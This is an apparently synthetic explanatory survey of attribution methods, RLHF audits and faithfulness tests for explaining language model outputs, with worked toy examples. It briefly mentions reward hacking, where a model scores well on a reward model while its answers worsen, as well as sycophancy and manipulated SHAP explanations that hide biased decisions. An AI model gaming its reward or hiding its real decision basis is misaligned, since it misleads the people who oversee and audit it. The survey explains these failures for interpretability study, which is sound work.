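# Attribution methods, RLHF audits and interpretability libraries as tools for explaining model outputs

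## What it means to explain a model's output

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on such models. A model learns how to pick its words by training on very large amounts of text, and what it learns is stored in billions of numbers whose meaning is not obvious to anyone. So when a model gets a fact wrong, refuses a harmless request or recommends against a loan, nobody can look up the reason in a written list of rules.

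Researchers have built three kinds of tool for explaining a model's output. Attribution methods score each part of the input, each training example or each internal component by how much it contributed to the answer. Researchers audit reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which people's preferences between answers shape the model, to find the preferences that produced a behaviour. Interpretability libraries are software packages that make both kinds of work practical. It is harder to tell whether the results describe the model's *decision logic*, the rule or computation by which it gets from an input to an output, well enough to predict what it would do with other inputs.

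### From text to probabilities

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words and a few special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

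$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

As a made-up example, suppose the vocabulary contained only "Austin", "Houston" and "Sacramento", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities would be 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The program picks one token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer therefore consists of hundreds of separate outputs, and an explanation of one may not apply to the next.

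A model's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers it learns during training. They stay fixed while the model answers. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes inside its layers while processing a prompt, and they change with every input.

Training uses a *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicted. For next-token prediction the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the actual next token. In the toy example the loss is 0.14 if the text continues with "Austin" and 4.1 if it continues with "Sacramento". The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that show how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Training moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

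Sarti points out in *Attribution, Tracing Influence to Inputs and Model Components* that gradients can also help explain outputs. The gradient of the probability of "Austin" with respect to the numbers that represent the prompt measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token.

### How training shapes the answers

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly web text. The result, a base model, continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives the example of prompting a base model with "What is the capital of France?" The model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web.

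The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, using the same loss as before. After this, its reply is that the capital of France is Paris.

Then developers collect *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person (or another model) preferred. They use these pairs to train a *reward model*, usually starting from a copy of the fine-tuned model, to rate the quality of any answer with a single number. During *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model can learn to score well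 on it while its answers get worse.

Early RLHF recipes used modest amounts of data. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which became the model for later recipes, used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning and preference training differ in two ways that matter for tracing a behaviour to its origin. Fine-tuning pushes the model, token by token, towards an answer that somebody wrote. Preference training compares whole answers, so a habit can grow out of thousands of mild preferences even if no single training text displays it. The meaning of the output probabilities also changes. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) describes pretraining as estimating a distribution, so a probability of 90 per cent for "Austin" is a guess about how such a text would continue. A model that only maximised reward would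 put all its probability on the best-scoring answer, and only the penalty for drift prevents this.

Current training recipes are more complicated. Developers can skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, which is called direct preference optimization. They can also reward answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, then some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Some developers now train several specialist models and merge their skills into one final model. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten specialists, according to Lambert. An auditor would then have to trace a preference through several models to reach the one people use. Simpler pipelines also combine signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes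 reinforcement learning on reward signals from various sources, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour, so knowing what one signal rewards is of limited use to an auditor who doesn't know its weight.

### Three meanings of "why"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin". Explaining this output means identifying why the model produced it.

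Someone who asks why a model produced an output may want to know which part of the prompt mattered. The model may depend on different parts than a reader would expect, which here are "Dallas" and "capital" far more than "Fact". *Input attribution* methods answer the question by scoring words, tokens or passages.

The person may instead want to know where the model got its answer. Some of the pretraining text presumably linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, and *training data attribution* tries to identify the examples that influenced the output. Whether the model stops after "Austin", adds a paragraph on the city's history or praises the user's question depends largely on fine-tuning and preference data. An RLHF audit investigates such tendencies.

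Knowing the prompt and the training data does not settle whether the model worked out the state first and then its capital, or had memorised which city name goes with such a sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both, with one pathway going through Texas and a parallel one bypassing it. *Component attribution* examines these intermediate steps by scoring how much internal parts of the model contribute to the output. The parts may be individual neurons, whole layers or *features*, which are directions in activation space that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.

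Sarti relates the three by treating a prediction as dependent on the prompt and the learned weights, and the weights as dependent on the training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that separate research communities have been solving the same problem. In each case a function scores input features, training examples or model components, and the same techniques recur: changing one of these and observing the output, taking a gradient, or fitting a simple linear model to approximate the complicated one. The answers are still not interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues describe a prediction for which input attribution shows no reliance on a sensitive characteristic but component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern, so someone who checked only the input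 scores would miss the bias.

"Attribution" has another common meaning that is easy to confuse with these. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes a source that supports an answer from a training source that influenced the model to produce it. An atlas can confirm that Austin is the capital of Texas even if the model never trained on that atlas. A footnote in a chatbot's reply usually cites a supporting source, so the footnote by itself is not evidence of why the model answered as it did.

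### Plausible, faithful, and complete enough to predict

An explanation is *plausible* if it looks right to a person, and *faithful* to the degree that it matches what caused the output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes a case in which an explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Slack and colleagues tested SHAP, a widely used method for scoring input features, on a model they had built to base its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race. They manipulated the explanation so that SHAP credited a harmless attribute such as age, which would have falsely reassured anyone reading the scores.

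Sarti gives an example of attribution scores that look odd but may still be informative. He asked a model a yes-or-no question about a simple sum, and the scores for its "yes" were highest on the small grammatical words and lowest on the numbers. The model had tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, and the grammatical words mark the question as one that calls for a yes or a no. Sarti suggests that the scores reflect the choice of format more than the arithmetic. This hypothesis would have to be tested on further prompts, but it would be a mistake to dismiss the scores because they look odd.

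Even perfectly faithful scores don't fully reveal a model's decision logic. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the weights are both the contributions and the rule. A language model chains many nonlinear steps, so the scores no longer determine the rule. Suppose an attribution method gives "Dallas" 0.6, "capital" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Those scores fit a model that looks up the state and then its capital, but they fit equally well a model that has memorised "Austin" as the word to write when "Dallas" and "capital" occur together. The two models could differ on another prompt, such as one naming a small Texan town that hardly ever appears in print near "Austin". Sarti similarly notes that gradient scores concern a single example, so learning about the model's general behaviour requires computing them over a whole dataset.

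### Counterfactual tests

A *counterfactual* is what the model would have done had one thing been different. To test an explanation this way, an experimenter changes the supposed cause, keeps everything else the same as far as possible, and runs the model again. In Sarti's simplest example, a model completes "Welcome back, ladies and" with "gentlemen". The probability of "gentlemen" falls sharply when "ladies" is blanked out, so "ladies" gets a high score. To test the influence of a training example, the experimenter trains the model again without it. To test an internal step, the experimenter overwrites activations partway through the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

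Researchers treat such tests as the usual standard of proof because claiming that something contributed to an output implies that the output would have been different, or at least less likely, without it. The tests measure this directly, and even a sensible-looking explanation can fail them.

It also has weaknesses. A removed word has to be replaced with something, and the altered sentence may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's output reveals little about how it handled the original. Averaging over random replacements helps, but a hundred replacements per token takes a lot of compute for a long prompt. Changing one thing at a time also misses combinations. If a model has two routes to "Austin" and either would be enough, blocking one may not change the output, even though the model used both. Methods based on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, address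 this by averaging over all possible subsets of the pieces, but $n$ pieces have $2^n$ subsets. For training data, each subset would require training a new model. *Influence functions* avoid this by using gradients and curvature to estimate how the output would change if one training example had more or less weight. This takes less compute, but the accuracy of the estimate is uncertain.

Sengupta and colleagues distinguish after-the-fact methods such as SHAP, which they call correlational, from causal work on a model's internals. They also recommend a tracing method that Sankarapu helped to develop. Their distinction looks too sharp, because blanking out a word is also an intervention, and work on internals often begins with an approximation. The method in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, replaces part of the model with a more readable substitute and maps the steps inside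 that substitute. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the maps as hypotheses to check on the original model, and report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The tests a person can run depend on what they have access to. Anyone with a chat window can reword a prompt and compare the answers, but most of the other tools require access to the model's parameters, and some require records that only the developer holds.

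| Tool | What it takes in | What it returns | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (removing or replacing words) | A prompt and its answer | A score per word, from the change in the answer's probability | Running the model and reading its output probabilities |
| Gradient-based input attribution | A prompt and its answer | A score per token for how sensitive the answer is to it | The parameters |
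| Retraining without chosen examples | A training set and an answer | The change in the answer when the examples are missing | Training data, training code and computing power for repeated runs |
| Influence functions | An answer and candidate training examples | An estimated effect for each example | The parameters and the training data |
| Activation patching (copying activations from one run into another) | Two related prompts and a component | The change in the answer due to that component | The parameters and a way to overwrite activations |
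| Circuit tracing | A prompt and a readable substitute for part of the model | A graph of features and their connections | The parameters, activations and the substitute |
| RLHF audit | Preference data, a reward model, or models from before and after training | Traits that training appears to have rewarded | Whichever of these the developer has released or shares |
| Interpretability library | A model, a prompt and a choice of method | Scores, activations or altered outputs | For most methods, the parameters |

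## Tracing an output to the words of the input

Most input attribution methods come from work on classifiers, models that output only a label with a probability, such as "positive review, 93 per cent". Researchers later applied the methods to language models. A made-up classifier for two-word phrases is small enough for a reader to check the methods by hand.

Suppose it computes sentiment as

$$f(n,g) = g - 0.2n - 1.8ng$$

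where $n$ is 1 if the phrase contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and $g$ does the same for "good". The empty phrase scores 0, "good" scores 1, "not" scores −0.2 and "not good" scores −1. The last term holds the important part of the decision logic, which is that "not" reverses "good". With a real model nobody has such a formula, so a method has to work from outputs or gradients.

### Removing words and measuring slopes

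*Occlusion*, which Zeiler and Fergus applied to image networks in 2014, removes one piece at a time and records the change:

$$A_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x$ is the full input and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without piece $i$. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves "good", so "not" gets −1 − 1 = −2. Deleting "good" leaves "not", so "good" gets −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8.

*Gradient times input* replaces the deletion with a slope:

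$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The slope for "not" is −0.2 − 1.8g, which is −2 when "good" is present. The slope for "good" is 1 − 1.8n, which is −0.8 when "not" is present. Both inputs equal 1, so multiplying each slope by its input again gives scores of −2 and −0.8. In a language model, each token enters as a long list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the method adds up the products over the list. It scores every token in a single backward pass, whereas occlusion needs a new run for each token.

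The two methods agree here only because $f$ is a straight line in each variable when the other stays fixed. In a neural network, the slope at one point may poorly predict the effect of removing a word. The word scores also add up to −2.8, although the phrase scored only −1, because both methods attribute the full reversal to each word.

### Sharing out the total

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan wanted scores that add up to the output. Their method, *integrated gradients*, which they introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a *baseline* $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. It averages the slope along the way:

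$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

At a point $\alpha$ on the path from the empty phrase to "not good", both $n$ and $g$ equal $\alpha$. The slope for "not" is −0.2 − 1.8α, which averages to −1.1. The slope for "good" is 1 − 1.8α, which averages to +0.1. These scores sum to −1, the difference between the output for the phrase and the output for the baseline. This property, called *completeness*, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise or fall.

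Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the exact value. Choosing a baseline is less simple. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image for vision models and an embedding of zeros for text, but the scores depend on the choice. If the baseline is "good" instead of the empty phrase, only "not" changes along the path, so "not" gets −2 and "good" gets 0.

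Completeness alone doesn't determine the scores either. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved or bent paths also satisfy it. A path that adds "good" first and then "not" gives "good" +1 and "not" −2. The opposite order gives "good" −0.8 and "not" −0.2. Both pairs sum to −1.

The *Shapley value* was originally a way to divide a payoff among players, and it averages over all such orders. Its general formula is

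$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all pieces and $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out piece $i$. The bracket is the change from adding the piece to a subset, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that subset comes first. For "not" the changes are −0.2 and −2, with an average of −1.1. For "good" they are +1 and −0.8, with an average of +0.1.

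Shapley values match integrated gradients in this example. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) traces integrated gradients to Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, which extends Shapley values to quantities that vary continuously. In a neural network the two methods generally give different results, because integrated gradients uses inputs partway between a word and its absence, while Shapley values use only inputs in which each word is either present or absent.

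SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating the Shapley values of a model's inputs without running the model on every subset of them. A prompt of 100 tokens has about $10^{30}$ subsets. Some versions of SHAP use a sample of these subsets. GradientSHAP, a common choice for language models, averages gradients at points between a baseline and the input, so it is closely related to integrated gradients.

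The methods therefore differ on whether "good" raised or lowered the sentiment score. Occlusion gives −0.8, which correctly predicts that deleting "good" from this phrase raises the score from −1 to −0.2. The +0.1 is an average of a large positive effect without "not" and a large negative effect with it, so it doesn't match the effect of adding or deleting "good" in any of the four possible phrases.

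Neither pair of scores shows that "not" reverses "good". A different classifier, $h(n,g) = -1.1n + 0.1g$, also gives "not good" a score of −1, and its Shapley values are also −1.1 and +0.1. But it has no reversal, and it scores "good" alone at 0.1, whereas the original scores it at 1. As with the two hypothetical models that both wrote "Austin", the attributions alone are not enough to distinguish these classifiers. Extensions of the Shapley value that score pairs of words would recover the −1.8, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens has almost half a million pairs.

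### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), treats the model as a black box. It deletes random sets of words, records the output for each altered input, and fits a weighted sum to the results:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_k \pi_k\,\big(f(z_k) - b - w\cdot z_k\big)^2$$

Each $z_k$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which words remain, and $\pi_k$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. The fitted weights $w$ are the attributions. Researchers call the fitted sum a *surrogate model* because it stands in for the complicated model near this input.

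If all four versions of "not good" count equally, the fit gives "not" −1.1 and "good" +0.1, the same as the Shapley values. If each deleted word halves a version's weight, the values are −1.4 and −0.2. So the sign for "good" depends on a setting that the user may never have looked at. The surrogate also fits badly. With equal weights, it misses each of the four true outputs by 0.45. This error is a useful sign that the words interact, which users would miss if they saw only the attributions.

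### Passing relevance back through the layers

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* begins with the output and hands it back, one layer at a time. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, it receives a proportional share of the relevance $R_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Each layer passes on as much relevance as it receives, apart from small correction terms. The rule suits layers that compute weighted sums. The attention layers of a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, also multiply computed quantities by each other, and the rule doesn't determine how to divide the relevance between them. AttnLRP, a 2024 version for transformers, splits the relevance of such a product equally between its factors and adds rules for the other nonlinear steps. It needs about as much computation as a single gradient.

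In the sentiment example, the term −1.8ng passes −0.9 to each word, and the totals are again −1.1 and +0.1. But if the same function is written as $g(1-1.8n) - 0.2n$, the first product is −0.8, so "good" now gets −0.4. "Not" keeps −1.1, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the constant 1, which isn't a word. Integrated gradients gives the same result for both versions because it depends only on what the function computes, not on how it is written. Sundararajan and colleagues call this *implementation invariance*.

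| Method | "not" | "good" | Computation for an input of $m$ pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −2 | −0.8 | $m$ + 1 runs |
| Gradient times input | −2 | −0.8 | One run and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −1.1 | +0.1 | Typically 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| Shapley values | −1.1 | +0.1 | $2^m$ runs if exact, fewer with sampling |
| LIME, equal weights | −1.1 | +0.1 | As many runs as the user samples |
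| Relevance propagation, equal split | −1.1 | +0.1 | One run and one modified backward pass |

Attention weights are not attributions, although they are easy to draw as coloured lines between words. At each layer, a transformer's *attention heads* compute how much information a token takes from each earlier token, as positive weights that sum to one. The weights don't show what later layers do with that information. Because they are always positive, they also don't distinguish a word that counted against the answer from one that supported it. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights often correlate only weakly with other measures of importance, and that quite different weights can lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one counts as an explanation. Attention can still be useful evidence,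 but it needs to be checked against the effect of changing the input.

### What to explain in a written answer

A classifier has an obvious number to explain. For a written answer $r$ of many tokens, the usual choice is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly this answer to prompt $p$:

$$\log P(r\mid p) = \sum_t \log P(r_t \mid p,\, r_{<t})$$

The sum runs over the answer's tokens, and each term depends on the prompt and on the answer's earlier tokens, $r_{<t}$. To test an altered prompt, the researcher feeds the model that prompt with the original answer and reads off the token probabilities in a single run, instead of having the model write a new answer.

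This total combines the prompt's effects on every part of the answer. One sentence of the prompt may have determined a date and another the polite tone, and both raise the probability of the text. Researchers therefore often explain one sentence of the answer at a time. They can also explain why the model chose one word rather than another, as Yin and Neubig proposed in 2022. Suppose that in the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" raises the logits of "Austin" and "Houston" equally, while "capital" raises only that of "Austin". Both words then help explain why the model wrote "Austin", but only "capital" helps explain why it wrote "Austin" rather than "Houston". A third option, context length probing, measures how far the whole distribution over possible next tokens shifts.

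Even the scale used to measure the output can change the attributions for the same answer, and the finished picture rarely shows which scale was used. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 is much smaller than one from 0.5 to 0.6 (0.009 against 0.1), but on the log-odds scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, it is much larger (2.3 against 0.4).

### Long prompts

When a prompt includes whole documents, scoring each token is slow and the result is hard to read, so most methods for long prompts score sentences or passages instead.

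Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues adapted the surrogate idea to this case in *ContextCite* (2024). The procedure has four steps, which Liu, Kandpal and Raffel set out clearly in *AttriBoT* (2024):

1. Split the context into sources, such as sentences, and draw random masks that keep some and remove the others.
2. Run the model once per mask and record the probability of the original statement, on the scale just described.
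3. Fit a weighted sum of the sources to these values, with a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty, known as Lasso, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero.
4. Use each source's weight as its attribution.

The third step minimises

$$\sum_k \big(\tau_k - b - w\cdot v_k\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

where $v_k$ is a mask, $\tau_k$ the value recorded for it and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The method saves runs because only a few sources usually matter for a given statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each from a news dataset and a question-answering dataset. They counted a source as relevant if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Because relevant sources were sparse, a small number of masks was enough to fit a surrogate that predicted the effect of further removals.

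Random masks also help when two passages contain the same fact, a case that removing one passage at a time would miss. Some masks remove both passages, so the surrogate divides the credit between them. But the surrogate is still a weighted sum, so it would fail on "not good" for the same reason as LIME.

ContextCite has to fit a new surrogate for every statement. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry avoid this by removing sources from many examples, measuring the effects, and learning how well each attention head predicts them. They do this once and can then score the sources in a new example from its attention weights. Liu and colleagues reduce the computation occlusion needs by scoring groups of passages before individual ones, or by using a smaller model to discard unpromising passages. These shortcuts are faster but less accurate, and the smaller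 model may not rely on the same passages as the large one.

### Influence through the model's own words

*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) tracks how a model's activations change from token to token, extracts a few dominant patterns from the changes, and ranks words by how strongly they move the activations along those patterns. The researchers tested it only on classification, where the model writes one or two tokens. They describe text that depends on the model's own earlier output as an open problem for the method. In a translation from English to French, they point out, each French word goes back into the model and affects the next. Similarly, when a model works through a problem, its final sentence may depend mostly on what it wrote a moment earlier.

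Their results are also mostly about plausibility. They compared the rankings with lists of important words from GPT-4.1. On positive reviews with a small Llama model, their method recovered 76 per cent of the listed words, against 66 for integrated gradients and 50 for SHAP. When they masked the top-ranked words in hateful posts, the words chosen by integrated gradients reduced accuracy more than those chosen by their method on two of the three models.

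Walker and Ewetz addressed longer text in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (December 2025). They argue that existing methods score the prompt's effect on each generated sentence but discard the effects of generated sentences on each other, an approach they call *row attribution*. Their method, CAGE, keeps those effects in a graph.

Suppose a prompt contains "Ann has three boxes of four apples" and "She eats two". The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". An attribution method might give these invented shares:

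| Generated sentence | From "three boxes" | From "eats two" | From "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.9 | 0.1 | none |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Row attribution explains the final sentence with 0.1 for the boxes and 0.3 for eating two, so the boxes look unimportant. CAGE passes the 0.6 on to the sentences that produced the intermediate result. The boxes get 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and eating two gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. For longer answers the same calculation adds up every route through the graph. If $A$ is the table of direct shares, with a row and a column for every sentence, the total influence is

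$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends because a sentence can only influence later ones.

CAGE can start from any method that produces direct scores. Walker and Ewetz tried five, including occlusion and integrated gradients, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters. Their faithfulness test removes the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measures how quickly the probability of the original answer falls. On a multi-step question-answering dataset and a task of listing facts from the prompt, CAGE did better than row attribution in all 40 comparisons with the larger models, by 11 per cent on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on maths problems, by 16 per cent on average, and in another 40 with the smaller models on the first two tasks. Some of the differences were tiny. In one comparison, the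 scores were 0.184 and 0.185, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across examples.

The average gain of 40 per cent in the paper's abstract comes from another measure. Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems and counted how many real sentences received a roughly equal share of credit. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons, but even its best average was 0.635 out of 1. The measure also assumes that every real sentence matters about equally, which may not be true when a model solves the problem.

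To keep the calculation stable, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If it were given the Shapley values for "not good", it would drop "not" and give "good" all the credit. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that negative influence can be informative, but found that passing it through the graph led to exploding values and flipped signs. They present CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a description of the model's internal computation. The same caution applies to their fact-listing example, in which CAGE gave credit to facts that the model had already listed. They interpreted this as the model keeping track of those facts to avoid repeats, but the graph would give the facts some credit whenever an earlier list item had any positive score for a later one, whatever the reason.

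### Working from probabilities or text alone

Instead of choosing one substitute for a missing word, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over everything that could have stood there:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_{w} P(w\mid p_{\setminus i})\,P(r\mid p_{i\to w})}$$

The numerator is the probability of the answer given the actual prompt. The denominator is the average probability of the answer over every token $w$ in the vocabulary at position $i$, weighted by how likely each token is given the rest of the prompt. Language models only predict forwards, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to take the later words into account. A positive score means the actual word made the answer more likely than a typical substitute would have. If the rest of the prompt makes a word almost certain, its score is near zero even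 if the model relies on it, because nearly all the weight in the denominator goes to that same word.

One of their cases shows how such a score can lead to a useful test. They gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model a prompt labelled "Passage" and "Question" about the launch year of the Cassini space probe, and its reply was garbled. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the calculation favoured a fragment of "Sentence" in its place. After they changed the label to "Sentence", the model replied coherently, giving the year as 1997.

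The method has no settings to choose, but it takes a lot of computation. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt requires around a million substitutions. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most likely substitutes in future work. They tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters on seven prompts, and compared the score with five other methods on six of those models. The score usually did better than the other methods or about as well, though seven prompts are too few for a firm ranking. The researchers state that they make no claim about the model's decision process.

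Many commercial models return text without the probabilities this method needs. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) collect prompts and replies from such a model and train a small network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. They then train a second network to select the few prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the reply. Training takes 20,000 queries to the original model, and explaining replies afterwards takes none. Their version of LIME needs up to 1,000 queries per prompt, so at that maximum the two methods have used the same number of queries after 20 prompts.

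The paper tested the selections on biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. The model was run with only the selected facts, then without them, to measure how much better the text from the first run supported the original sentence than the text from the second. The difference was 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.228 for Gemma 2 9B. LIME did slightly better, with 0.131 and 0.250, while random selections scored below zero. Asking the model which facts mattered gave 0.066 for Llama but 0.289 for Gemma, so on this measure the paper's claim to beat self-explanation holds only for Llama.

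Once trained, the network runs without querying the model, so its scores reflect which prompt sentences usually go with such a reply. Rezaee and colleagues therefore call their attributions observational, not causal. In one example, a user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five." The reply began with a box of cookies. Their network assigned 0.82 of the credit to the request for a simple explanation, while two larger language models assigned 0.70 and 0.80 to the question about "half a dozen". Both attributions are plausible, and deciding between them would require querying the model again with one of the sentences removed.

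## Testing whether input attributions are faithful

Researchers can test an attribution by removing the words it scores highest. If the scores are faithful, this should change the output more than removing other words would. The results depend heavily on how researchers remove the words.

### Deleting the highest-scoring words

To draw a *deletion curve*, an experimenter ranks the words by score, removes the top 5 per cent, runs the model and records the output, then repeats this until no words are left. If the attribution is faithful, the original answer should become unlikely early on. An *insertion curve* starts from an empty input and adds words in the same order, so the answer should appear early. The area under either curve summarises it as one number.

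In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark popularised two simpler measures. They compare the full input $x$ with a selection $r$ of its highest-scoring words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(y\mid x) - P(y\mid x_{\setminus r})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(y\mid x) - P(y\mid r)$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 90 per cent probability of being positive, and an attribution selects the word "superb". If the probability falls to 30 per cent without "superb" and to 85 per cent with "superb" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both results are good, since comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency, defined this way, should be low. But if the review also contains "wonderful", deleting "superb" may barely change the probability, even if the model used both words. The selection then scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

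Real attributions also pass one test and fail another. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) drew the deletion and insertion curves for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how often its classification of film reviews flipped. Deleting words in the order given by integrated gradients flipped the classification slightly less often than deleting them at random (0.169 against 0.177, where higher is better), but integrated gradients clearly beat random order on the insertion test (0.128 against 0.172, where lower is better).

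Passing the test shows that the removed words affected the output, at least once the text had gaps in it. But text with a fifth of its words missing is unlike almost anything in the training data, so the answer may have changed only because the input no longer made sense. An attribution method can therefore pass by selecting words whose removal makes the sentence unintelligible. Filling the gaps with plausible words, as Shilpika and colleagues do when they calculate their scores, keeps the text natural but adds new content, so replacing "superb" with "terrible" measures the effect of adding "terrible" as well as that of removing "superb".

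Deletion tests are also biased towards attribution methods that work by deletion. Value Zeroing blanks out a word's contribution inside the model and measures the effect. In Huang and Chan's comparison, it had the best average deletion score on Llama and the second best on a Mistral model, partly because the method and the test measure nearly the same thing.

### Controlling how much text remains

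In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer version of these tests. They treat each score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in nine runs out of ten, and in the tenth the experimenter replaces its embedding with zeros. Their measure of sufficiency, for which higher is better, is

$$\frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D)}{D_0}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the model's original next-token probabilities and those for the altered text, and $D_0$ is the same distance when every embedding is zero. The matching measure of comprehensiveness makes high-scoring words the likeliest to disappear and reports $D/D_0$.

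Huang and Chan noticed that a method can score better on sufficiency just by leaving more of the input intact. In a made-up example, method A scores three words 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and method B scores them 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04. B's scores are the squares of A's, so both methods rank the words identically. But A keeps 1.5 words on average and B keeps 1.01, so A's altered text will usually stay closer to the original.

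Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average over the $m$ words equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With a target of about 0.337, $\alpha$ is 2 for A and 1 for B, and the difference between them disappears. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. The correction almost completely changed the sufficiency ranking for Llama on film reviews. The original and corrected scores are on different scales, so only the rankings are comparable.

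| Method | Words kept on average | Original score | Original rank | Corrected score | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 1 | 0.590 | 3 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 2 | 0.551 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 3 | 0.585 | 4 |
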